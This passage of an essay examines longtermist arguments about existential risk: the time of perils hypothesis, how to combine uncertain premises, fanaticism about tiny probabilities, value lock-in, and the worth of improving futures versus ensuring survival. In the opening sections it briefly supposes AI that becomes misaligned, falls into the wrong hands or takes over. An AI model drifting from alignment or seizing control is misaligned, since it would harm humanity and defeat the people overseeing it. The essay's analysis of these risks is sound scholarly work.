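Technological maturity presents a similar problem. It would end new discoveries, but humanity would first have to survive all the dangerous ones. If there were a hundred, each with an independent 1% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have only a 37% chance of reaching maturity. AI might compress these discoveries into a few decades. If each discovery poses a one-off risk, the faster pace wouldn't change the 37% unless it also made each discovery harder to handle. But it would shorten the dangerous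 period, which would make those decades very influential if people had time to do anything useful in them.

Old dangers may also remain. *The discount rate is not zero* argues that AI could be aligned at first and later become misaligned or fall into the wrong hands, so people would have to keep guarding it, as they do nuclear weapons. It estimates that humanity can expect about 8,200 more years, which implies a risk of about 1.2% per century if the risk is constant. A commenter added that this kind of risk tends to grow with the number of people who could cause a disaster. For example, ten laboratories handling the most dangerous pathogens might be safe enough when a hundred would not be.

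There may also be dangers that nobody has thought of. Bernard considers their absence the least plausible of his premises about future safety, although it is hard to say how likely such dangers are. As he states it, the premise can hold even if people today don't foresee every danger, as long as the AI systems they develop know of each one and have a strategy for dealing with it in time. Unforeseen dangers also matter less if the same protection works against many kinds of danger, as independent settlements around distant stars would.

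### Multiplying the premises

Rethink Priorities concludes that low credence in the whole argument is reasonable, and that anyone relying on it alone must be comfortable acting on a chance of less than 1%. Bernard illustrates this by supposing that all 18 premises are necessary, equally likely and independent. The table shows the results, with a row for 90% and a column for the four broad claims added for comparison.

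| Credence in each | All 18 premises true | All four claims true |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0000000015% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.00038% | 6% |
| 75% | 0.56% | 32% |
| 90% | 15% | 66% |

(Bernard's figure for 25% credence in all 18 premises is a hundred times too high.)

The gap between the columns is a reason to be cautious about the method. Dividing a claim into more parts makes it look less likely unless each part gets a higher credence than the whole. People often fail to raise their credences enough, which is called the multiple-stage fallacy, and Bernard acknowledges that his illustration is open to it. Some of his premises are also unnecessary. A commenter, MichaelStJules, pointed out that the argument would work even if AI were the only existential risk, and Bernard agreed.

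The premises aren't independent either. As Bernard notes, an AI that could solve the other existential risks would also be more likely to be able to stop a misaligned AI. We should therefore estimate how likely each premise is if the earlier ones are true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that aligned AI could deal with the other risks. If it could, there might be an 80% chance that it could hold off misaligned AI, and if it could do both, a 70% chance that it would stay aligned. The chance of all three is then 28%, compared with 12.5% for three independent premises at 50% each. Adding a 50% chance that no unforeseen danger defeats the AI lowers this to 14%. These numbers are invented, but they show that someone can seriously doubt every step and still give the conclusion a probability well above 1%.

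*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a similar warning about the opposite calculation, the chance of avoiding several different permanent disasters. It points out that the separate probabilities can't generally be multiplied, because the disasters may overlap or share causes.

Dependence between premises can also weaken the argument. The argument requires that AI be hard to align, since otherwise AI would pose little danger now, and that aligned AI stay aligned indefinitely. But if alignment is hard to achieve once, it is probably also hard to maintain through thousands of years of changes and successors. People who fear AI because it is hard to control therefore have less reason to expect it to keep later centuries safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, and that AI would stay aligned with a probability of 20% if it is hard and 80% if it is easy. Each premise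 then has a 50% chance of being true, but the chance that both are true is only 10%, rather than the 25% it would be if they were independent.

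## Acting when later risk is unknown

Nobody knows how high existential risk will be after this century. Someone can think the risk will probably stay high and still see some chance that it will become very low. That chance may account for most of the expected value of survival, because humanity can expect a very long future only if the risk is very low. This is the strongest reply to the argument that high risk makes survival less valuable, since it doesn't require believing that the risk will fall.

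### Averaging over possible levels of risk

Suppose someone thinks the risk is the same in every century and considers 20% and 0.2% equally likely. Their average estimate is 10.1%. In the constant-risk model, surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*, or about 9.9*v* at a risk of 10.1%. But survival would be worth 5*v* at the higher risk and 500*v* at the lower one, so its expected value is 252.5*v*. Averaging the risk first understates the expected value of survival by a factor of about 25.

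The two methods also give very different chances of a long future. At a constant risk of 10.1% per century, humanity would have about a one-in-42,000 chance of lasting 100 centuries. If the constant risk is instead equally likely to be 20% or 0.2% per century, the chance is about 41%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the risk is 0.2%.

Rendall, who teaches international relations and political theory at the University of Nottingham, makes a similar point in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a 2024 critique of Thorstad. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. If that rate were constant and certain, humanity would have less than a one-in-22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high. Rendall argues that someone who finds both estimates equally credible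 should end up much closer to Ng's. At 0.01% a year, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 37%, so even odds between the two rates give a chance of about 18%, the same as a constant rate of 0.017% a year. Over a single century, the equivalent constant rate is close to 0.055% a year, halfway between the two estimates.

However, uncertainty doesn't always make reducing risk more valuable. If the risk is the same in every century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1*v* whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%, so it is worth 0.1*v* to someone who doesn't know which. Multiplying a tenth of the average risk by the average value of survival would give 2.6*v*, which is too high because survival is worth least when there is most risk to remove.

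The averages can be multiplied only if this century's risk and later risk are independent. If people know that this century's risk is 20% and think later risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 5*v*. That is 50 times what it would be worth if the 20% risk were certain to continue.

### A small chance that the danger ends

The philosopher Richard Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. Thorstad had concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. Chappell replies that even a model that deserves 99% credence has little effect on the expected value if vastly more is at stake in the remaining 1%. He makes an exception for cases where an equally large possible loss cancels the possible gain.

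On Thorstad's figures, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160*v* if the danger lasts two centuries at 20% risk each and later risk is 0.01% per century. A 1% credence in that case contributes 1.6*v* to the expected value, while a 99% credence in permanent danger contributes about 0.1*v*. The 1% credence contributes far more if each century of the safe era is worth more than the one before. The table applies Thorstad's growth formulas from the start of the safe era.

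| Growth in the safe era | Value of the cut if the danger ends | Contribution at 1% credence | Credence that contributes 0.1*v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160*v* | 1.6*v* | 1 in 1,600 |
| Linear | 1.6 million *v* | 16,000*v* | 1 in 16 million |
| Quadratic | 32 billion *v* | 320 million *v* | 1 in 320 billion |

Without growth, the possibility that the danger will end matters only to someone who takes it fairly seriously, but with quadratic growth it matters even to someone who is almost certain that the danger will continue.

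Rendall thinks a lasting fall in risk is much more likely than that. His credence of 5% or 10% would contribute 8*v* or 16*v* even without growth. He argues that some dangers are step risks and that others may not exist at all. If nobody can build superintelligent AI, for example, humanity won't face that danger in any century. That example was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now, after two more years of rapid progress in AI. Rendall also notes that most catastrophes would leave survivors. This is a good reason to lower an estimate of extinction risk, but less of a reason to lower Ord's estimate of one in six, which covers more than extinction.

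In *Contra Thorstad*, Bentham's Bulldog takes the argument much further. Even a 0.01% chance that the future could contain 10⁵² people gives an expected 10⁴⁸ people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then save 10²⁸ lives in expectation. The post adds that even a civilisation that lasted only 10,000 years could create huge numbers of happy digital minds.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that Thorstad could avoid this conclusion only if the probability of a future fell as fast as its value rose. Anyone who doubts that pattern even slightly should give some credence to the probability falling more slowly, and that possibility would then dominate the calculation. But the same reasoning applies to a stranger who promises to create 10⁵² happy people in return for your wallet. Chappell dismisses such offers by giving them vanishingly low credence, and says people may do the same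 with any claim they sincerely think deserves it. He finds the time of perils far more credible. So the calculation doesn't remove the need for an argument about how likely a safe future is.

### Thorstad's answer

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, replies to both of them. He objects to assigning a claim a probability such as 1% without new evidence for it, and then relying on the size of the stakes. Anyone can invent high-stakes possibilities, such as his "time of carols" hypothesis, in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would happily give that a probability below one in 10¹⁰⁰, and thinks most specific claims about the distant future must have very low probabilities because they can't all be true.

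The time of perils hypothesis also has to be quite specific to support astronomical values. As Thorstad describes it, risk is 10–20% this century, falls within a few centuries by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000, and then stays low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. He doesn't think it is obvious that this has a probability near 1%, or even near one in 100,000.

Chappell replied in the comments that his 1% was only meant to illustrate how expected value works, and that the time of carols is far less credible than the time of perils. He is right that calling the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" or the arguments for it "inconclusive" doesn't show that reducing risk has a low expected value. But Thorstad is right that a reader who starts with a credence of one in a billion has been given no reason to raise it to 1%. The comparison with carols is still unfair,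 because people want to survive and will try to make themselves safer, whereas nobody is working towards endless carols.

Risk could also fall without staying low, so the two possibilities need separate credences. If one century in ten remained as dangerous as this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth only about 1*v*, as calculated earlier, so a 1% credence in that future would contribute 0.01*v*.

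The philosopher Nick Beckstead thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity less than a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years. Sittler replies that such a low estimate no longer seems overconfident once we describe the feat as surviving ten million centuries in a row. Even a constant risk of one in a million per century would leave about a one-in-22,000 chance of surviving that long.

A commenter on Chappell's post, tobycrisford, first argued similarly that believing in a very long future means assigning implausibly tiny risks to distant centuries. He later withdrew the objection after realising that the risk in the *N*th century only has to fall in proportion to 1/*N* for the expected value of the future to be infinite. This decline is much gentler than the time of perils requires, and it fits the idea that surviving *N* centuries is evidence of a risk below about 1/*N*.

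A slow fall in risk supports very high stakes only if the value of each century also grows. Suppose the risk in the *N*th century is 1/(*N* + 5), so that it falls from one in six in the first century to one in 15 in the tenth and one in 105 in the hundredth. The expected length of the future is then infinite, but humanity can expect only about 72 centuries within the next billion years, compared with five at a constant risk of one in six. If the value of each century grows linearly, however, the next billion years are worth about 50 million *v*, compared with 30*v* at constant risk.

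### When tiny probabilities decide everything

Suppose someone is 99.9999% sure that the danger is permanent, and gives the remaining one-in-a-million probability to the quadratic case in the table. That case contributes 32,000*v* to the value of the cut, and permanent danger contributes 0.1*v*. Almost all of the cut's value then comes from a possibility that the person thinks is almost certainly false. Philosophers call a decision theory *fanatical* if it prefers any chance of a gain, however small, to a certain, modest gain, provided the possible gain is large enough. Maximising expected value is fanatical if there is no upper limit on value.

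Not every appeal to a small probability is fanatical. In an earlier post, *x-risk agnosticism*, Chappell compares existential risk to the risk of disaster at a nuclear power station, which needs safety engineers even if that risk is below one in a thousand. Chappell also rejects putting 99.9% of the world's resources into reducing existential risk, because this would rely too heavily on one view of the world.

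Some people have proposed ignoring probabilities below a fixed threshold. Thorstad cites thresholds of about one in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, one in a million from Émile Borel and, more recently, five in 10¹⁶ from the philosopher Bradley Monton. The probability to compare with these thresholds is the chance that an action makes the difference between extinction and a long, safe future, which is smaller than the credence that such a future is possible. The table calculates this chance by multiplying that credence by the fall in risk, ignoring any further dangerous centuries. For the fall in risk, it uses Todd's estimate that $100 billion could lower the risk by one percentage point, and Tarsney's deliberately low figure.

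| Action | Fall in risk | Chance of making the difference at 1% credence | At one-in-a-million credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a tenth of a 20% risk | 2 points | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| Spending $100 billion (Todd) | 1 point | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Spending $1 million (Todd) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10¹³ |
| Spending $1 million (Tarsney) | 2 in 10¹⁴ | 2 in 10¹⁶ | 2 in 10²⁰ |

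At a credence of 1%, the two largest actions pass every threshold. A gift of $1 million passes only Monton's threshold on Todd's estimate, and none on Tarsney's. At a credence of one in a million, even the largest actions fail Condorcet's and Borel's thresholds. So the worry about fanaticism has little force against a large programme based on a credence of 1% or more. It becomes serious for such a programme at credences below about one in a thousand, if we use Condorcet's threshold, and for a single donor at much higher credences.

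It isn't clear that donors should consider their gifts separately. A single vote is very unlikely to decide a national election, but a party isn't fanatical for campaigning. Thorstad accepts that the probabilities look much larger when people consider their efforts together. He quotes Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, who point out that wearing a seat belt on a 500-mile drive guards against a one-in-a-million risk of death. They suggest that $1 billion of well-aimed spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. But if there is only a 1% chance that a long, safe future would follow, the chance of securing that future falls to one in ten million, which is below Borel's threshold.

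Thorstad mainly worries that longtermists will use the same reply repeatedly. They may assign a 1% probability to the time of perils, another 1% to an enormous population, and another to the moral theory that makes it all matter. In the quadratic case, the cut in risk is worth 32 billion *v* if everything goes well. Each independent 1% divides that by 100, so the cut is worth 3.2*v* after five of them and 0.03*v* after six, when the probability is one in a trillion. Thorstad adds that some arguments for longtermism require its best options to be *much* better than the alternatives, since only very high stakes could outweigh other moral duties. Those arguments still work only with fewer reductions. Larger estimates of the future's value can offset more reductions, but the probabilities keep shrinking and fanaticism becomes harder to avoid.

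Tarsney reaches a similar view of the longtermist case as a whole. The case looks robust for people who maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities, but on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on those probabilities. Rethink Priorities' credence of less than 1% in the AI version of the time of perils is low enough to make people uneasy, but still many orders of magnitude above the probabilities that make fanaticism hard to accept.

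Bentham's Bulldog accepts fanaticism and thinks the expected value of survival is infinite, because there is some chance that people will learn to create infinitely many happy minds. An infinite expected value would make the level of later risk irrelevant, but it would also make actions hard to compare. As the commenter Arepo pointed out, if one option has infinite expected value because of this possibility, so does every other option that leaves it open. *High risk, low reward* adds that humanity can reach only a finite amount of space, and that there is no settled theory of how to make decisions about infinite values.

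### Present danger as evidence about later danger

Learning that a period is dangerous can change what people should expect afterwards. Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid that was likely to hit the Earth in 2068. This century's risk would rise sharply, but people would have no reason to expect more asteroids in later centuries, so surviving this century would be worth about as much as before. Now suppose biologists found that anyone with a kitchen and a few hundred dollars could make a virus that kills everyone. That knowledge, and the danger it creates, would probably outlast the century, so surviving this century would be worth less than people had thought.

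Suppose the person who gives even odds to 20% and 0.2% now sees several narrow escapes from catastrophe, which are four times as likely if the risk is high. Their credence in the high risk rises to 80%, and their estimate of this century's risk rises from 10.1% to about 16%. In the first two columns of figures, the danger has a general cause and the risk is the same in every century. In the last two, the danger is specific to this century. The estimate for this century rises by the same amount, but later risk is still equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%.

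| | General cause, before | General cause, after | Specific cause, before | Specific cause, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk this century | 10.1% | 16% | 10.1% | 16% |
| Value of surviving it | 252.5*v* | 104*v* | 252.5*v* | 252.5*v* |
| Removing 0.1 percentage points | 0.25*v* | 0.10*v* | 0.25*v* | 0.25*v* |
| Removing a tenth of the risk | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 2.6*v* | 4.1*v* |

Suppose we learn that this century's existential risk is higher than we thought. If the cause also raises risk in later centuries, the value of surviving this century falls by more than half. The value of an absolute reduction in this century's risk falls in the same proportion, and a fractional reduction becomes no more valuable. If the cause is specific to this century, a fractional reduction becomes about 60% more valuable.

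People will often be unsure which kind of danger they have found. If there is a 10% chance that the cause is specific, and the narrow escapes don't change that chance, the discovery raises the value of removing a tenth of the risk from about 0.35*v* to 0.5*v*, but lowers the value of removing 0.1 percentage points from 0.25*v* to 0.12*v*. This century can therefore look more influential to someone who expects effort to remove a fixed share of the risk, and less influential to someone who expects it to remove a fixed number of percentage points.

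Sittler describes two pictures of where existential risk comes from. If a few causes, such as great-power war and pandemics, account for most of the risk, then humanity can deal with them one by one, and a long period of survival would be strong evidence that it had done so. But if technology is like a bottomless urn from which people keep drawing inventions, each draw may be deadly however well they have handled the earlier ones. High risk now therefore suggests much more risk in later centuries on the second picture than on the first. *The discount rate is not zero* supports something close to the second picture, arguing that existing threats linger, people keep creating new ones, and causing a disaster keeps getting easier.

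A general danger also gives donors little reason to favour the present over a later period. Suppose the person with even odds, before seeing any narrow escapes, considers leaving money to people ten centuries from now. If humanity is still alive then, there is about a 90% chance that the low estimate was right. The estimated risk in that century is therefore only about 2%, roughly a fifth of today's estimate, but survival is worth about 450*v* instead of 252.5*v*. Removing 0.1 percentage points of risk would be worth 0.45*v* to people living then, nearly twice the 0.25*v* it would be worth to people living now. But the donor also has to multiply by the 54% chance that humanity lasts that long, which roughly cancels the advantage.

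## Periods that are influential without being dangerous

People who are almost certain to survive can still have great influence over the long-run future. They may be able to lower a small risk cheaply, as astronomers do with asteroids. Even with no risk of extinction, they may be able to change what humanity does with a long future, for instance by shaping values or institutions that last.

### The value lock-in view

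MacAskill describes two views that could lead someone to think the present is the hinge of history: the time of perils view and the value lock-in view. According to the value lock-in view, a coming technology will let the people alive at the time maintain their values indefinitely and so control the broad course of the future. He associates this view mainly with Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect that technology to be AI more capable than people.

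The period before lock-in would be influential even if humanity were certain to survive it. Suppose two constitutions are equally likely to govern the next billion years, and life would be twice as good under one as under the other. Someone who makes the better constitution one percentage point more likely raises the expected value of the future by about 0.7%. Raising the chance of survival from 99% to 99.7% would do about as much good.

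Earlier generations could share in this influence by shaping the values of the people alive when lock-in happens. MacAskill allows that even people in 1600 might have had a lasting effect on values through religious institutions.

A common objection is that all such effects "wash out" over time and only extinction is permanent. Forethought replies that a history of constant change doesn't show that change will continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. An effect matters for the very long run only if it could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's existence, and predictably makes the future better or worse.

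Few past events clearly meet all three conditions. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 that killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect, and their faith had disappeared from Europe by 1350. That effect has lasted for centuries, but it is hard to know how it will change the distant future. Forethought gives the American Founding Fathers as a more hopeful example. If the United States leads the development of advanced AI and builds liberal ideas into lasting institutions, the Founders will have influenced the long-run future in a direction they would have liked.

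Lock-in could also happen without anyone planning it. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely, and auctioning them would give a lasting advantage to whoever was richest at the time. Forethought estimates, by judgement rather than with a model, that about a third of the variance in the future's value will disappear this century, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover.

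*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, expresses doubt that any power could keep its values stable and impose them everywhere forever. It adds that even a power that dominated the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This second point is weaker, because lock-in that lasted a billion years would still be extremely important.

People may also mistake their own time for a decisive one. MacAskill cites Li Si, a philosopher who urged the ruler of Qin to unify China because it was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". The ruler succeeded, but his dynasty fell about 15 years later. Li Si was wrong about the dynasty, though the idea of a unified Chinese empire lasted about two thousand years.

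### Four ways to change humanity's trajectory

Ord's chapter *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives a general way to compare such effects. It graphs the value produced each year from now until humanity dies out, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Ord considers four simple changes to the curve: moving it earlier, compressing it in time, raising it by a fixed amount, and raising it by a fixed proportion.

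Let *T* be the number of years humanity lasts, and let *q*_now, *q*_end and *q*_avg be the value of a year now, at the end and on average. The last column of the table applies Ord's formulas to an invented future that lasts a million years, in which the value of a year rises steadily from 1 unit to 19 and averages 10. The advancement is one year, the gain is a millionth of a unit, and the other changes are one part in a million.

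| Change | What happens | Added value if the end date stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything happens *a* years sooner | (*q*_end − *q*_now) × *a* | 18 units |
| Speed-up | Progress runs *s* times as fast | (*q*_end − *q*_avg) × (1 − 1/*s*) × *T* | 9 units |
| Gain | Every year is better by a fixed amount, *g* | *g* × *T* | 1 unit |
| Enhancement | Every year is better by a fixed share, *e* | *e* × *q*_avg × *T* | 10 units |

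None of the four requires a change in extinction risk. Raising the chance of surviving the near future by a millionth of its current value would add 10 units, the same as the enhancement, because both multiply the value of the whole future. Ord thinks such a small improvement in survival is much easier to achieve than a one-year advancement, which might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

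The advancement also doesn't become more valuable if humanity lasts longer. If the future in the example lasted a billion years, with the same starting and final values, the advancement would still be worth 18 units, but the enhancement would be worth 10,000.

Advancements and speed-ups can do harm if they also bring the end of humanity closer. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* gives the example of a technology that inevitably causes extinction soon after its discovery. If humanity reached every discovery a year sooner, it would also end a year sooner. In the table's example, the advancement would then lose 1 unit and the speed-up would lose 10. Ord notes that an advancement could still be good if it let humanity skip some of the risk.

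A lasting change also has to be one that wouldn't have happened anyway. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably caused an advancement, bringing its benefits forward, rather than a permanent speed-up. The phonetic alphabet arose only once, so its inventors may have made a more lasting difference. Saving a species or a work of art from destruction is a good candidate for a gain, because nobody could replace either one later. Ord thinks the most plausible enhancements involve improving values before they become locked in. Preventing extinction more easily counts as a change that wouldn't have happened anyway, because nobody could reverse an extinction later.

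### The argument for better futures

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter as much as, or more than, making survival more likely. He divides the value of the future into two factors. *Surviving* is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe this century that would leave the future with almost no value. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

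In his main example, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%. Eliminating the 20% risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill's summary of the series, concedes that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. But the risk would have to be much higher than Ord's estimate of one in six. If Flourishing is 10%, the shortfall in Flourishing is nine times as large a problem as a 50% risk of catastrophe, and the two problems are equal only if the risk is 90%.

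Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Ord suggests that an existential catastrophe would leave at most about a tenth of the value the future would otherwise have held. A future locked in at a tenth of what humanity could have achieved might therefore count as an existential catastrophe for Ord, but MacAskill counts it as survival.

The more important objection is that nobody may know how to raise Flourishing. A large gap between the likely future and the best one doesn't mean that people can close it, just as a high risk doesn't mean that they can reduce it. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his position. The post *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* argues that society is too complex for anyone to shape its long-term outcomes with even moderate confidence, and that most efforts might help in some futures and do harm in others. A commenter on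 MacAskill's summary gave the example of rights for digital minds, which could protect those minds from abuse but could also leave humans powerless if digital minds outnumbered them.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) estimates that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel out. It points out that work on AI takeover once looked hopeless too, but became practical after years of research and the founding of new organisations. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that donors can already find effective projects. In the main example, one percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight points of survival, so a Flourishing project does at least as much good as a survival project if it adds at least an eighth as many points.

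Danger may also be a sign that survival is worth less. In an example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and 19% Flourishing, or badly run, with a 38% risk and 1% Flourishing. If people prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world. The future they save has an expected Flourishing of only 1.9%, so using the 10% average across the two worlds would overstate the value of saving it about fivefold.

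Some things that make a world more dangerous could also make it better to live in. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* argued that competition between companies and between countries has driven human progress but also increases the danger from AI. A single world power might make humanity safer but its future worse. The example therefore depends on whether the things that make a world dangerous also make it bad to live in.

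Effects like these are a reason to model survival and quality together, and in 2025 Rethink Priorities proposed extending its work on extinction risk to do so. In the proposed model, an action can change the risk in each future year, the value of that year, or both, and the model includes how long the change lasts. Suppose a world government would cut this century's risk from 20% to 10% but make every later year 20% worse. If the future after this century has a value of 1 when humanity is certain to survive without such a government, the policy would lower its expected value from 0.80 to 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), even though a model of extinction risk alone would show an improvement.

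### Catastrophes that humanity survives

The usual case for giving priority to extinction assumes that humanity would recover from anything less. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question this assumption. They compare catastrophes by a *long-term value ratio*:

long-term value ratio = share of all present and future lives lost / share of present lives lost

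Extinction has a ratio of 1, because it destroys everything in both senses. Suppose another catastrophe kills 10% of the people alive. If the population recovers, so that only 1% of all present and future lives are lost, the ratio is 0.1. If the population stays 10% smaller forever, the ratio is 1, and if it shrinks further, the ratio is above 1. (Alexandrie's online summary of the work gives these directions the wrong way round.)

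The ratio of a danger's long-run losses to its immediate ones measures cost-effectiveness only if governments already spend sensibly on behalf of people alive today. Such governments would spend on each danger until an extra dollar did the same amount of good for those people whichever danger it went to. A donor who cares about all generations should therefore favour the dangers with the highest ratios.

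Whether the population recovers depends on how many children the survivors have. Alexandrie and Eden compare three models:

- If social norms determine family size, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. The population stays smaller in proportion, and the ratio is 1.
- In the Malthusian model, survivors have more land and other resources each, so they have more children until the population recovers. The ratio is below 1.
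- In the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use to study modern fertility, survivors are richer but also earn higher wages, which makes time spent raising children more costly. With standard numbers, the population partly recovers if the catastrophe kills less than about 13% of people, but shrinks further if it kills more.

A war that killed half of all people and destroyed half of all factories and other capital would leave each survivor with as much capital as before. On standard assumptions, wages and family sizes would not change, so the population would stay at half of what it would otherwise have been, and the ratio would be 1. Preventing such a war would then be as cost-effective as preventing extinction.

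The same reasoning applies where there is no catastrophe. Alexandrie and Eden consider saving a life with bed nets for $5,000 and adding $40,000 of capital, so that capital per person stays the same. If the population stays proportionally larger for the rest of a future with 10²⁴ people, each $100 spent adds about 275 billion lives. That is roughly 1,000 times an earlier estimate by Greaves and MacAskill for biosecurity spending.

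Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking this figure literally. The figure assumes that today's fertility patterns will last as long as humanity does, even through changes such as cloning or digital minds. The assumption about governments is also doubtful, because Shulman and Thornley's calculations suggest that governments spend too little on preventing the largest catastrophes even if only people alive today count. An extra dollar spent there may therefore do more good than the ratio implies. Still, the models show that recovery can't be assumed without argument.

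### Why lasting improvements also need safe centuries

A better constitution or a larger population benefits later people only if those people exist. In the constant-risk model, making every century 1% better raises the value of the whole future by 1%. The table compares a 1% improvement with removing a tenth of this century's risk. In the third column, the improvement has a 10% chance of ending in each century.

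| Risk in every century | 1% improvement that lasts as long as humanity | 1% improvement that may end | Removing a tenth of this century's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04*v* | 0.03*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 2% | 0.49*v* | 0.07*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 10*v* | 0.09*v* | 0.1*v* |

If existential risk is 0.1% in every century, people who can make a permanent 1% improvement have far more influence through that improvement than through reducing risk, because eliminating all of their own century's risk would be worth only *v*. If the risk is 20% in every century, the same improvement is worth 1/250 as much. An improvement that soon ends is worth little, however low the risk is.

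In Forethought's model too, the chance of surviving later centuries multiplies the value of both kinds of work, so high risk in those centuries makes both less valuable without changing which is better. The bed nets are an extreme case. If extinction risk were 20% in every century, humanity could expect only about four more centuries, and $100 would add about 0.01 lives instead of 275 billion.
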